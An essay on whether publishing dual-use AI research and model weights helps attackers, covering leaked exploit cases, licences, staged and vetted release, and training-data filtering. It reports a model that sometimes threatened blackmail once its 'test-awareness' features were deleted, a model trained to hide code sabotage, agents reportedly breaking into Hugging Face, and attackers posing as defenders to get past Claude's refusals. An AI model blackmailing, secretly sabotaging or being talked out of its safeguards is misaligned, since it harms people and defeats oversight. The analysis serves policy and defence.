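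An attention schema might help drones coordinate or help a camera system judge what people are looking at. Farrell and Ziman measured the benefit for artificial agents predicting one another, so the schema's value for watching humans is a guess. Buyers would be paying for better predictions and have no use for any experience that came with them. A military officer would have good reason to avoid a weapon that might have interests of its own.

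Much surveillance work doesn't seem to need a workspace. With its workspace patterns deleted, Claude could still judge the sentiment of a text and pick facts out of a passage about as well as before. The operators of the Qianyue tool, which looked for calls to protest, used a small Llama model to sort text in a similar way. An agency that wanted help with complicated plans would need multi-step reasoning, but it could download a capable open-weight model without knowing or caring whether the model had a workspace.

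The appearance of consciousness would be more useful to such an agency than consciousness itself. Butlin and Lappas expect people who believe that a system is conscious to trust it more and tell it more. An intelligence service or a romance fraudster could exploit this with a false companion. But an ordinary chatbot can play that part with a few lines of instructions, so withholding workspace code would not prevent it.

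Anthropic's lens is the release with the most obvious potential for misuse. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could have blackmailed an executive but never did. When the researchers deleted patterns such as "fake" and "fictional", which indicated that the model had recognised the situation as staged, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Somebody with an open-weight model might use the same method to remove patterns that make the model cautious. Forum members already remove safety training by other means, so the added risk is probably small. The lens also helps defenders. In a model that researchers had trained to sabotage code, it revealed "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of answers that looked normal. The lens is therefore dual-use in the everyday sense, whether or not any of the models is conscious.

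## Theory and precedent on whether publication helps attackers

Like Anthropic's lens, many publications can help both attackers and defenders, so their effect on security depends on who gains more from them. Computer-security researchers have argued about this for decades, mainly over whether to publish software flaws, and AI researchers have borrowed many of their answers.

### Who gains from a publication

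Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether answers borrowed from other fields fit AI. In February 2019 OpenAI had announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but withheld its larger versions for fear of misuse. Critics replied that malicious people could easily build their own, that defenders have to study an attack to prepare for it, and that secrecy gives poor protection. Two master's students at Brown University made their own version of GPT-2 to prove that it was easy to do.

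A publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not have had it otherwise. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore expect the largest gains in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. Let $a$ be the chance that a group can apply a publication, and $d$ the chance that such a group would have got the knowledge anyway. Publication then raises the group's chance of being able to use the knowledge by

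$$a\,(1 - d).$$

Some invented numbers show the pattern.

| Group | Can apply it ($a$) | Would have it anyway ($d$) | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious amateur | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Organised fraud gang | 60% | 10% | 54% |
| Large intelligence agency | 95% | 90% | 9.5% |

Which attackers benefit depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight helps experts who had almost reached it themselves. Code helps people who could not write the program from the paper, and model weights help those who could not afford to train the model.

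How much publication helps defenders also depends on whether a good remedy exists and what it costs to get it to everyone. Software flaws are usually easy to remedy, because a programmer can often write a fix within weeks and computers install it automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to remedy. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with ones that had no master key. Publishing nuclear engineering helps defenders even less, since the design of a uranium centrifuge is no help to someone building a bunker.

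Shevlane and Dafoe think that AI is often closer to the locks, whose weaknesses are hard to fix, because it can imitate people. They cite criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The criminals exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and can't be patched. Software that detects fake voices might have to listen to everyone's calls, and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. The makers of Grover, a program that writes false news articles, found that articles selected to get past their detector were harder to detect afterwards, unless they retrained the detector on many of the new articles.

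They tentatively conclude that publication makes misuse worse in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This does not settle whether to publish, because they deliberately leave out benefits such as scientific progress and economic growth. The argument is also weaker for AI that breaks into computers, because it often exploits software flaws that can be fixed. But some of the weaknesses it exploits are human. The FortiGate intruder relied on weak passwords, which software updates don't fix.

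### Ideas, attention and the case for openness

Information can be dangerous even if it contains no runnable code. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it. One kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, where the details are what an attacker needs. An idea hazard can help an attacker even without details, because a competent group may only need to hear that something is possible. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known ideas is worth pursuing. Bostrom's example is an al-Qaeda memo whose author became interested in biological weapons because the group's enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

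Leaked weights are a data hazard, and a company can try to contain them by removing copies. It cannot make people forget the idea of connecting a model to hacking tools. The FortiGate intruder used that idea to build a private harness. Security companies create attention hazards when they announce that criminals favour a particular free tool, but they may still be right to do so because defenders need the same warning.

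Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, point out that the Montréal Declaration on responsible AI includes both sides of the argument. One of its principles recommends restricting access to research when misuse is likely and would endanger the public, while another says that research should remain "open and accessible to all". Whittlestone and Ovadya trace much of the disagreement to different factual beliefs about how bad misuse would be compared with the concentration of power that secrecy brings, whether holding research back works, and whether far more dangerous systems are coming soon.

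Events have largely settled the last question for hacking. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Whether holding back works is still an open question, though researchers can now measure part of the answer.

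Whittlestone and Ovadya also point out that a laboratory can choose what to release, when and to whom, rather than publishing everything or nothing. Even in 2019, few laboratories released everything needed to run and reproduce their work. Whittlestone and Ovadya want established institutions to govern these decisions, partly so that a company can't use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping valuable research to itself. This is a serious worry because outsiders can't tell whether a company is withholding a model for safety or for profit.

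### Marginal risk and its baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing marginal risk, the harm that a release adds:

1. Describe the attack and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open-weight models.
3. Establish how well existing defences work.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
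5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) applied a framework for assessing marginal risk to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. Those six may still be correct, but none of them alone showed that open-weight models had increased the risk.

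The method produces different results for different harms. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because anyone could fine-tune an open image model on photographs of a particular person, and many such models ran on a phone or laptop. They judged the added risk low for finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools, defenders could use the new models too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models.

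The judgement about software flaws is now out of date. It rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that stronger models would not change the balance dramatically. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, on security fixes for the Firefox browser. Firefox's source code is public, so outsiders can read a fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The test provides evidence of ability that was missing in 2024, though it does not show that criminals are doing this.

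A deeper problem is that comparing each release only with the one before it hides their combined effect. Suppose ten laboratories publish models one after another, and each model raises a fraudster's success rate by two percentage points over the last. Every laboratory can truthfully say that its own release added little, yet together they have added 20 points. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tell researchers to disregard the argument that somebody else would soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

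The two approaches suit different decisions. Marginal risk is the better guide to the effect of one release, given how everyone else behaves. A conference or government that sets a rule for everyone changes how they all behave, so it should count the 20 points. Kapoor and colleagues say their method can't determine whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the risk against the benefits.

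### The unilateralist's curse

A rule for the whole field is hard to maintain because one dissenter can defeat it. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous method, and each has an independent 5% chance of releasing it. All ten hold back with probability $0.95^{10}$, so the chance that at least one releases it is

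$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%.$$

With 20 laboratories it is 64%.

A laboratory can publish harmful research in good faith. Suppose several laboratories could release the same work, the release would do more harm than good, and each laboratory makes an honest but imperfect estimate of its net benefit. If the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true value, and that value is 1.645 standard deviations below zero, 5% of estimates will be positive, and a laboratory that makes one of them will publish. The laboratory that publishes is therefore likely to be the one that has overestimated the benefit most, so a laboratory that finds itself alone in favour should doubt its own judgement.

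Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should share their reasoning and, in some cases, defer to the group. If release required six of the ten laboratories to agree, the same 5% error rate would produce a mistaken release only about three times in a million. Giving every laboratory a veto would be too strict, because if each had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a harmless and useful release, at least one would block it 40% of the time.

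The 40% figure assumes that the ten laboratories make mistakes independently, but real laboratories read the same papers and hire from the same universities. If all ten always made the same mistake, the chance of a release would stay at 5%. If they shared only some mistakes, it would usually fall between 5% and 40%.

If a laboratory gives weights to 1,000 approved researchers, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of passing them on, the chance of a leak is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. Meta's identity checks on LLaMA applicants could lower the chance for each person, but every approval added another person who might leak the files.

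### How long withholding lasts

If someone else will eventually publish a comparable model, a laboratory that withholds its own only gains time. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day since January, it took the leading open-weight model and found the last date when the leading closed model was not significantly better on a combined score from many tests. This standard is generous to open-weight models because it allows for uncertainty in the scores. When Epoch required the open-weight model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

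AISI concentrated on hacking, giving models 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In the simulated attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Estimate | Ability tested | Lag |
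|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter standard |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in models from the first nine months of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. Epoch used different tests and a newer model, GLM-5.3, so its October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

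Even a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. According to The Decoder, the two institutes later tested Kimi K3 together and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a particular flaw). Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

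Suppose Alder, the imaginary laboratory, finishes Heron on 1 January, lets selected defenders use it and keeps the weights private. The defenders need a month to find the flaws that Heron can exploit, software companies need another month to write fixes, and customers take three months to install them, so the work is done on 1 June. If the lag is four months, anyone can download a comparable model on 1 May, and customers are exposed for a month. If the lag is seven months, a comparable model becomes available on 1 August, two months after customers have installed the fixes.

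Besides fixing software, defenders can use the time to replace equipment that no longer receives updates and to require a second check at login, which the FortiGate victims lacked. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a jump in disclosures of software flaws after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which is some evidence that defenders do use the time. But a disclosure protects only people who install the fix, and the Firefox test shows that it can also help an attacker.

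The calculation relies on past lags predicting the next one. AISI warns that its result doesn't show whether open-weight models will reproduce the advances of April 2026. Epoch thinks its figure may be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on published ones. Defenders also have longer than the lag suggests if a laboratory gives them access before it announces a model, because both organisations compared models that were already available to them.

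The lag also depends on what the leading laboratories do. A rival can catch up sooner by distilling Heron if Alder sells access to it. If Alder published the weights, every rival could build on them, and the next open-weight model would probably be better. The delay would be much longer if the few companies that publish strong models stopped doing so. Four months is therefore roughly what one laboratory gains by acting alone, and a poor estimate of what a general agreement would achieve.

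Withholding disadvantages defenders who are not on Alder's list. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Hugging Face also has many engineers who know how to use such a model, so its success is weak evidence that a hospital could do the same.

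### EternalBlue and WannaCry

Nobody has publicly documented a full path from leaked AI code to a crime, so the best tests of these theories come from leaked hacking tools. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in how Windows computers share files, and America's National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly used it for years. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. On 12 May somebody released WannaCry, ransomware that used EternalBlue to spread between computers without anyone clicking on anything. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

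The fix had been available for 59 days when the WannaCry attack began. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 health service trusts, and that the infected organisations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Shevlane and Dafoe's question about how hard it is to spread a remedy therefore matters even for software. Automatic updates reach a home laptop overnight, but a hospital may be unable to update a computer because its scanner works only with an old version of Windows.

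The security company Symantec later reported that a Chinese-linked group had been using related NSA tools since at least 2016, before the Shadow Brokers published anything. The leak therefore gave little to some of the most capable attackers, though it helped others a great deal. American prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer over WannaCry in 2018. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive program that struck in June 2017 and also used EternalBlue. Even state hackers can be in the Goldilocks zone if they are able to use a tool but have not found the flaw behind it.

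The EternalBlue case gives little support for secrecy in general. While the NSA kept the flaw secret, every Windows user was vulnerable to anyone else who found it. Telling Microsoft led to a fix, whereas publishing a finished exploit let anyone use it. The effects depended on what people disclosed, when and to whom, as Whittlestone and Ovadya's distinction suggests.

### Hacking Team

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spyware to governments. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of its internal files, including emails, exploits and the source code of its main product. Within days, criminals had added one of the exploits, which targeted Adobe's Flash media player, to the attack kits they sold. Adobe released a fix three days after the leak, and the exploit became less useful as people installed the fix.

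The source code stayed useful for longer. In 2020 the security company Kaspersky described spyware hidden in two computers' firmware, the built-in program that starts the machine. Its makers had adapted Hacking Team's leaked code, which Kaspersky could tell by comparing it with the original. The wider campaign had targeted diplomats and members of charities. The case covers all four steps, from the theft to later use of adapted code, although nobody has firmly identified the people who adapted it.

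The leak also had public benefits that a security calculation would leave out. For example, the files proved that the company had sold spyware to Sudan's government.

### Trenchant and Coruna

The third case involved an insider, Peter Williams, who was general manager of Trenchant, the hacking-tools unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Over three years he stole at least eight exploit components meant for sale only to the US government and selected allies, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* reports that he sold them for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and was sentenced to 87 months in prison. The buyer was Operation Zero, a Russian broker that says it resells exploits to customers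 outside NATO, including the Russian government (Uren, 2025).

Prosecutors said the tools would have let Russia into millions of devices. Zetter reports in *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* that Williams's lawyer said he had chosen the ones "least likely to create harm". Both sides had an interest in his sentence, and outsiders can't examine the tools.

According to the US Treasury, quoted in *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools*, the broker sold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", whom the Treasury did not name. L3Harris also found an unauthorised seller offering a component, which it identified from company data inside. Neither report shows what any buyer did with the tools.

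Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a kit of 23 iPhone exploits that three users deployed during 2025. In February, Google captured parts of it from a customer of a surveillance company. In the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid the same code on hacked Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using the full kit on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google connected the three because each used the same framework to deliver the exploits.

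Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had built at least part of Coruna, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. This makes Williams a natural suspect, but nobody has shown that he sold Coruna. Pixel Envy notes that TechCrunch's reporter left open how the kit got out. Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) went too far in calling Coruna "definitely" American based on two anonymous sources.

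| | How it got out | How it spread | Known later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | Not publicly established | Free publication | WannaCry and NotPetya |
| Hacking Team's code | An intruder copied it | Free publication | Criminal attack kits, firmware spyware |
| Trenchant's components | Williams stole them | Sale through a broker | None described in public |
| Coruna | Not publicly established | Possibly resale | Russian espionage (suspected), theft of cryptocurrency |

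Google sees the Coruna kit as a sign of a market in "second hand" exploits. Coruna worked on iPhone software up to version 17.2.1. Apple fixed one of the flaws that Coruna needed on the newest of those versions in January 2024, 13 months before Google first saw the kit. The criminals could still make money from people who had not updated. Google also warns that the kit's techniques can outlast its individual exploits, because attackers can combine them with newly discovered flaws.

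### How far the comparison holds for AI code

These cases support several of the theory's predictions. Nobody could take back the copies, and the tools reached people whose aims were quite different from those of the original owners. The Coruna and Hacking Team cases also suggest that a leak can remain dangerous for years after the first fixes. The same could happen with leaked AI code.

A finished exploit is much easier to use than most of the AI code that has leaked. WannaCry's makers only had to attach EternalBlue to their own program, while training code is of little use by itself. Prices fit this difference, since Williams received up to $500,000 per component on average, while TeamPCP's asking price for Mistral's repositories came to about $56 each. The comparison is rough, because TeamPCP was in a hurry and may not have found a buyer. Exploits are also expensive because they lose value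 once the software's maker learns of them, whereas a language model works just as well when everyone has it.

The leaks also differ in marginal risk. Few attackers had anything like EternalBlue before the Shadow Brokers published it, whereas code for rival tools was already public when Claude Code's leaked.

Investigators would also have more trouble tracing AI code than exploits. Google recognised Coruna's framework on a website, and Kaspersky matched firmware with a published original, but a fraudulent email written with stolen weights looks the same as one written with a rented model. The lack of documented crimes involving leaked models is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a similar lack would be for exploits.

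The closest AI equivalent of EternalBlue would be the weights of a model that is very good at writing exploits. Microsoft's fix stopped EternalBlue on every computer that installed it, but the holder of such a model could move on to the next flaw, or start from the fix itself, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox. Defenders could use the same model to look for flaws first, but they would still have to get each fix installed. In 2017, many hospitals had not installed even that one fix 59 days after Microsoft released it.

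## What restrictions on release have achieved

Developers that consider a model too dangerous to give away have tried several restrictions short of secrecy. They have attached lists of forbidden uses to the weights, published smaller versions first, sent copies only to people who applied, and kept the weights on their own servers for approved customers to use there. The looser restrictions barely slowed people who meant to ignore them. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers, the tightest restriction, has sometimes shut out the defenders it was supposed to help.

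### Licences

Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* bans use of the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". It also bans fraud, spam and malware. Meta kept the military ban for Llama 3 and Llama 4. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also bans removing the model's safety measures.

Criminals, arms makers and surveillance developers have all used Llama models despite the acceptable use policy. The operator of Nytheon AI sold them to criminals, engineers at AVIC used one to jam simulated radar, and the developers of the Qianyue tool apparently used one to look for calls to protest. None of them had to get past a technical barrier. The policy asks users to report violations, but a military unit is unlikely to report its own. ChatBIT became known because its makers described it in a journal, and researchers who fear a complaint can stop publishing.

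If Meta found a violator abroad, it would have to show that this person had accepted the terms and then find a court with jurisdiction over that person. Someone who downloaded the files from a third party may never have accepted the terms. Meta could claim copyright infringement instead, but it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Against a Chinese army institute, Meta would probably need a Chinese court to rule in its favour. There appears to be no public record of Meta suing anyone over its ban on military use.

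The ban had more effect on companies that sell to Western governments and employ lawyers than on the Chinese researchers who ignored it. It restrained the contractors who respected it until November 2024, when Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 companies that would help to supply it. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security* (Clegg, 2024) describes how one of them, Oracle, was using Llama to summarise aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could find faults faster. The policy's wording does not distinguish this relatively harmless work from choosing bombing targets.

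Clegg defended the exception largely on grounds of competition. He expected a worldwide standard for open models to emerge whether or not the United States took part, and he wanted it to be American. The same reasoning counts against the ban itself, because an army that wants to comply with licence terms can use DeepSeek R1, whose licence permits military use.

Meta has since dropped the ban for at least one model. In August 2026 it released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). That licence doesn't forbid any uses, so it allows a Chinese arms maker to build on the model. Amanda Brock, head of the open-technology group OpenUK, called it "markedly different from Llama" in its licensing but added that Meta had published only the weights, without the training data or code, Saini (2026)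 reports in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers*. In an essay published the same day as the model, Mark Zuckerberg criticised American "restrictions" that he said benefit foreign laboratories, according to Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*.

### Staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019. The smallest, with 124 million parameters, came out in February, and a version with 774 million came out in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion, followed on 5 November with its code, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). OpenAI thought larger models were more open to misuse because they write more coherently. VentureBeat reported that each pause was meant to give researchers time to study one size before the next came out. OpenAI also shared models with selected partners, and said in August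 that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, could still change its plan for the full model.

The two Brown University students who copied GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, trained their own 1.5-billion-parameter version and put the weights online soon after OpenAI's August release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that delaying a model's release works only if others find the model difficult to replicate. OpenAI had described its method in a paper, so the students needed mainly text, computing time and some programming. The nine-month delay therefore gave OpenAI about six months of exclusivity, close to the lag between closed and open-weight models today.

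When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat and that motivated people could build such models without a release. Anyone could download the students' copy for more than two months before then, and no wave of machine-written propaganda is known to have come from it. This evidence is rough, but GPT-2's limitations probably prevented more misuse than OpenAI's delay did.

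The delay also hindered people trying to detect machine-written text. OpenAI found that a larger model's writing was harder to recognise, but that detectors trained on it were more accurate and robust. Researchers who had only the small model therefore had worse training data for their detectors. This is a practical example of the argument from scrutiny, that outsiders can study a model's weaknesses or build defences against it much more easily if they have it.

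Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". OpenAI's policy director, Jack Clark, told MIT Technology Review that the field needed to create examples of how to handle high-stakes research. GPT-2 became such an example. In 2026 Meta declined to publish the weights of its Muse Spark model, citing safety, then promised in August to open a version, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. It has since released Muse Spark Open. Such a delay is useful only if somebody uses it to test the model or prepare for its misuse.

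### Application-only download

Meta tried to let university researchers examine the first LLaMA in detail while keeping it away from businesses and people who might abuse it. The weights leaked about a week later. This approach is weak because a single careless or dishonest recipient can make the weights available to everyone.

Suppose again that each recipient has an independent 0.1% chance of passing on the files. A developer that wanted to keep the chance of a leak to 5% could approve only

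$$n = \frac{\ln 0.95}{\ln 0.999} \approx 51$$

people. That is enough for a small scientific collaboration, but far too few to open a model to the world's universities. With 1,000 recipients, each would need to have less than a one-in-19,000 chance of leaking it, and no identity check can establish that.

Stricter selection would probably exclude students and researchers at little-known institutions first, because a company has trouble checking who they are. They also have the most to gain from access, since their universities can't afford to train a large model. A company could mark each copy differently to trace leaks. That might deter some recipients from leaking the files, but it would not remove leaked copies from circulation.

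After the LLaMA leak, approved researchers still had to obey the ban on commercial use, while anyone else with the leaked files could ignore it with little risk. Giving copies only to approved applicants suits a small group whose members know one another, or material that will soon be out of date, but it is a poor way to keep a widely wanted model private for years.

### Vetted access

Anthropic and OpenAI avoid this problem by keeping the weights on servers that they or their cloud partners run.

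Anthropic used this arrangement for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to find and fix flaws in their own systems before models this capable became common. Early finds included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that processes video. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the flaw.

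By June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders can't check that total, because publishing a list of unrepaired flaws would help attackers. A count of repaired flaws would be more informative, and Anthropic says the bottleneck is now verifying, reporting and fixing what the model finds. Anthropic originally promised the project up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source organisations, so less than 4% of the amount promised was cash for the people who repair free software. The model can also write repairs, but a volunteer still has to check them.

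Vetted access to Mythos Preview failed even faster than the application system for LLaMA. Members of a private chat group reportedly gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced it. The consequences were much smaller than for LLaMA because Anthropic could block the way they got in. The strongest argument for keeping weights on a server is that the developer can recover from such a failure.

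The restrictions mainly hurt defenders who are not on the list. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, giving priority to those whose software many others depend on. It estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the 200 or so partners made up about one in a thousand. A small hospital benefits when a partner repairs software the hospital uses, but it still has to find the weaknesses in its own network.

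Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. By early August OpenAI was already delaying its model Astra because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In October Anthropic replaced the invitation list with a verification programme that has three levels of access. The price of a million tokens of input has also fallen, from the $25 that partners paid for Mythos Preview once their credits ran out to $8 for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

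Customers also depend on the company and its government for access to a restricted model. If a hospital in another country has already downloaded a model, a government can't switch it off. In June 2026, the US government suspended access to Mythos 5, even for vetted partners. Anthropic later announced that it had restored the model for "a set of US organizations", although its partners included organisations abroad.

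OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models without the outer filter that screens requests about hacking. Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security work. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) compares how often the company's models answered requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login.

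| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outer filter in Blue hardly changes the result because the model itself has also been trained to refuse such requests. OpenAI's own test covers techniques for breaking in, but doesn't measure how often Blue refuses an investigator who wants help reading the records of an attack.

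At 95%, preventing misuse depends almost entirely on checking the customer. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write a program that gets past a Mac's password protection and reads the browser's stored login data, while the other three versions refused. A security tester may have a good reason to request such a program, but a thief who sells stolen logins could request it too. OpenAI verifies identities, monitors use and requires legal declarations. Since September 2026 it has also required individual users to log in with a physical security key, which is sensible because stolen accounts are bought and sold.

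OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Google fixed the high-severity flaw that OpenAI described in detail. To reach organisations with less money, OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to local governments, community banks, non-profits and others. This partly addresses the complaint about poorer institutions, but only while the subsidy lasts.

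### When safeguards block the investigator

The best-documented complaint about hosted models comes from Hugging Face, which was attacked in July 2026. The company wanted to use language models to reconstruct the attack from records of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and malicious code, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would normally take days.

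The problem is hard to solve with better filters alone, because an attacker who wants to improve a malicious program and an investigator who wants to understand it may paste the same code into the same model. The investigator can explain that the work is defensive, but GTG-1002's operators also told Claude that they were defenders. Vetted access is meant to distinguish the two by checking customers in advance. Hugging Face didn't say which models it had tried or whether it had joined any such programme, so its experience shows a fault in the ordinary service but not whether Glasswing or Daybreak would have helped.

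Hugging Face concluded from this that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, but said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Delangue, its chief executive, went further in an interview with Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. He said that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the blocked requests were still a real problem. Sacks's argument is weaker, because a task that Chinese models handle without trouble could still help attackers.

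Hugging Face also benefited from running a model on private machines because the stolen credentials in the records never left the company. By default, Anthropic keeps what customers send to its Mythos models for 30 days to check for misuse. It is developing an alternative that would keep the data on the customer's systems, and some existing customers can already avoid storage. Until such arrangements are common, a bank investigating a break-in may have to choose between using the strongest model and keeping confidential data on its own systems.

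Restrictions on customers couldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face, because the agents were already inside the laboratory that made them.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

None of these restrictions changes what a model can do once somebody has its weights. Developers usually train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, but people who hold the weights can undo that training. Some researchers have therefore tried to produce models that never learn the dangerous material.

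In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested ways of filtering text about biological threats out of training data. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of differently filtered text. A program first flagged documents containing at least two words from a list of terms common in research related to biological threats, which were about 8% of the main training set. The stricter filter discarded every flagged document. The milder filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, but for the last 50 billion it used a small language model to read the flagged documents and keep those that seemed harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

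The researchers then tested the models with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, while random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer without being given the question, which left 868. They also made a version of 1,076 questions that never showed the model the four options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

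The effect of the filtering also lasted. The researchers trained the filtered models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology they had left out, in up to 10,000 steps, and the models still had much less knowledge of it than the unfiltered one. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Filtering is a large improvement, though the test used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training, and a wealthy group could afford far more.

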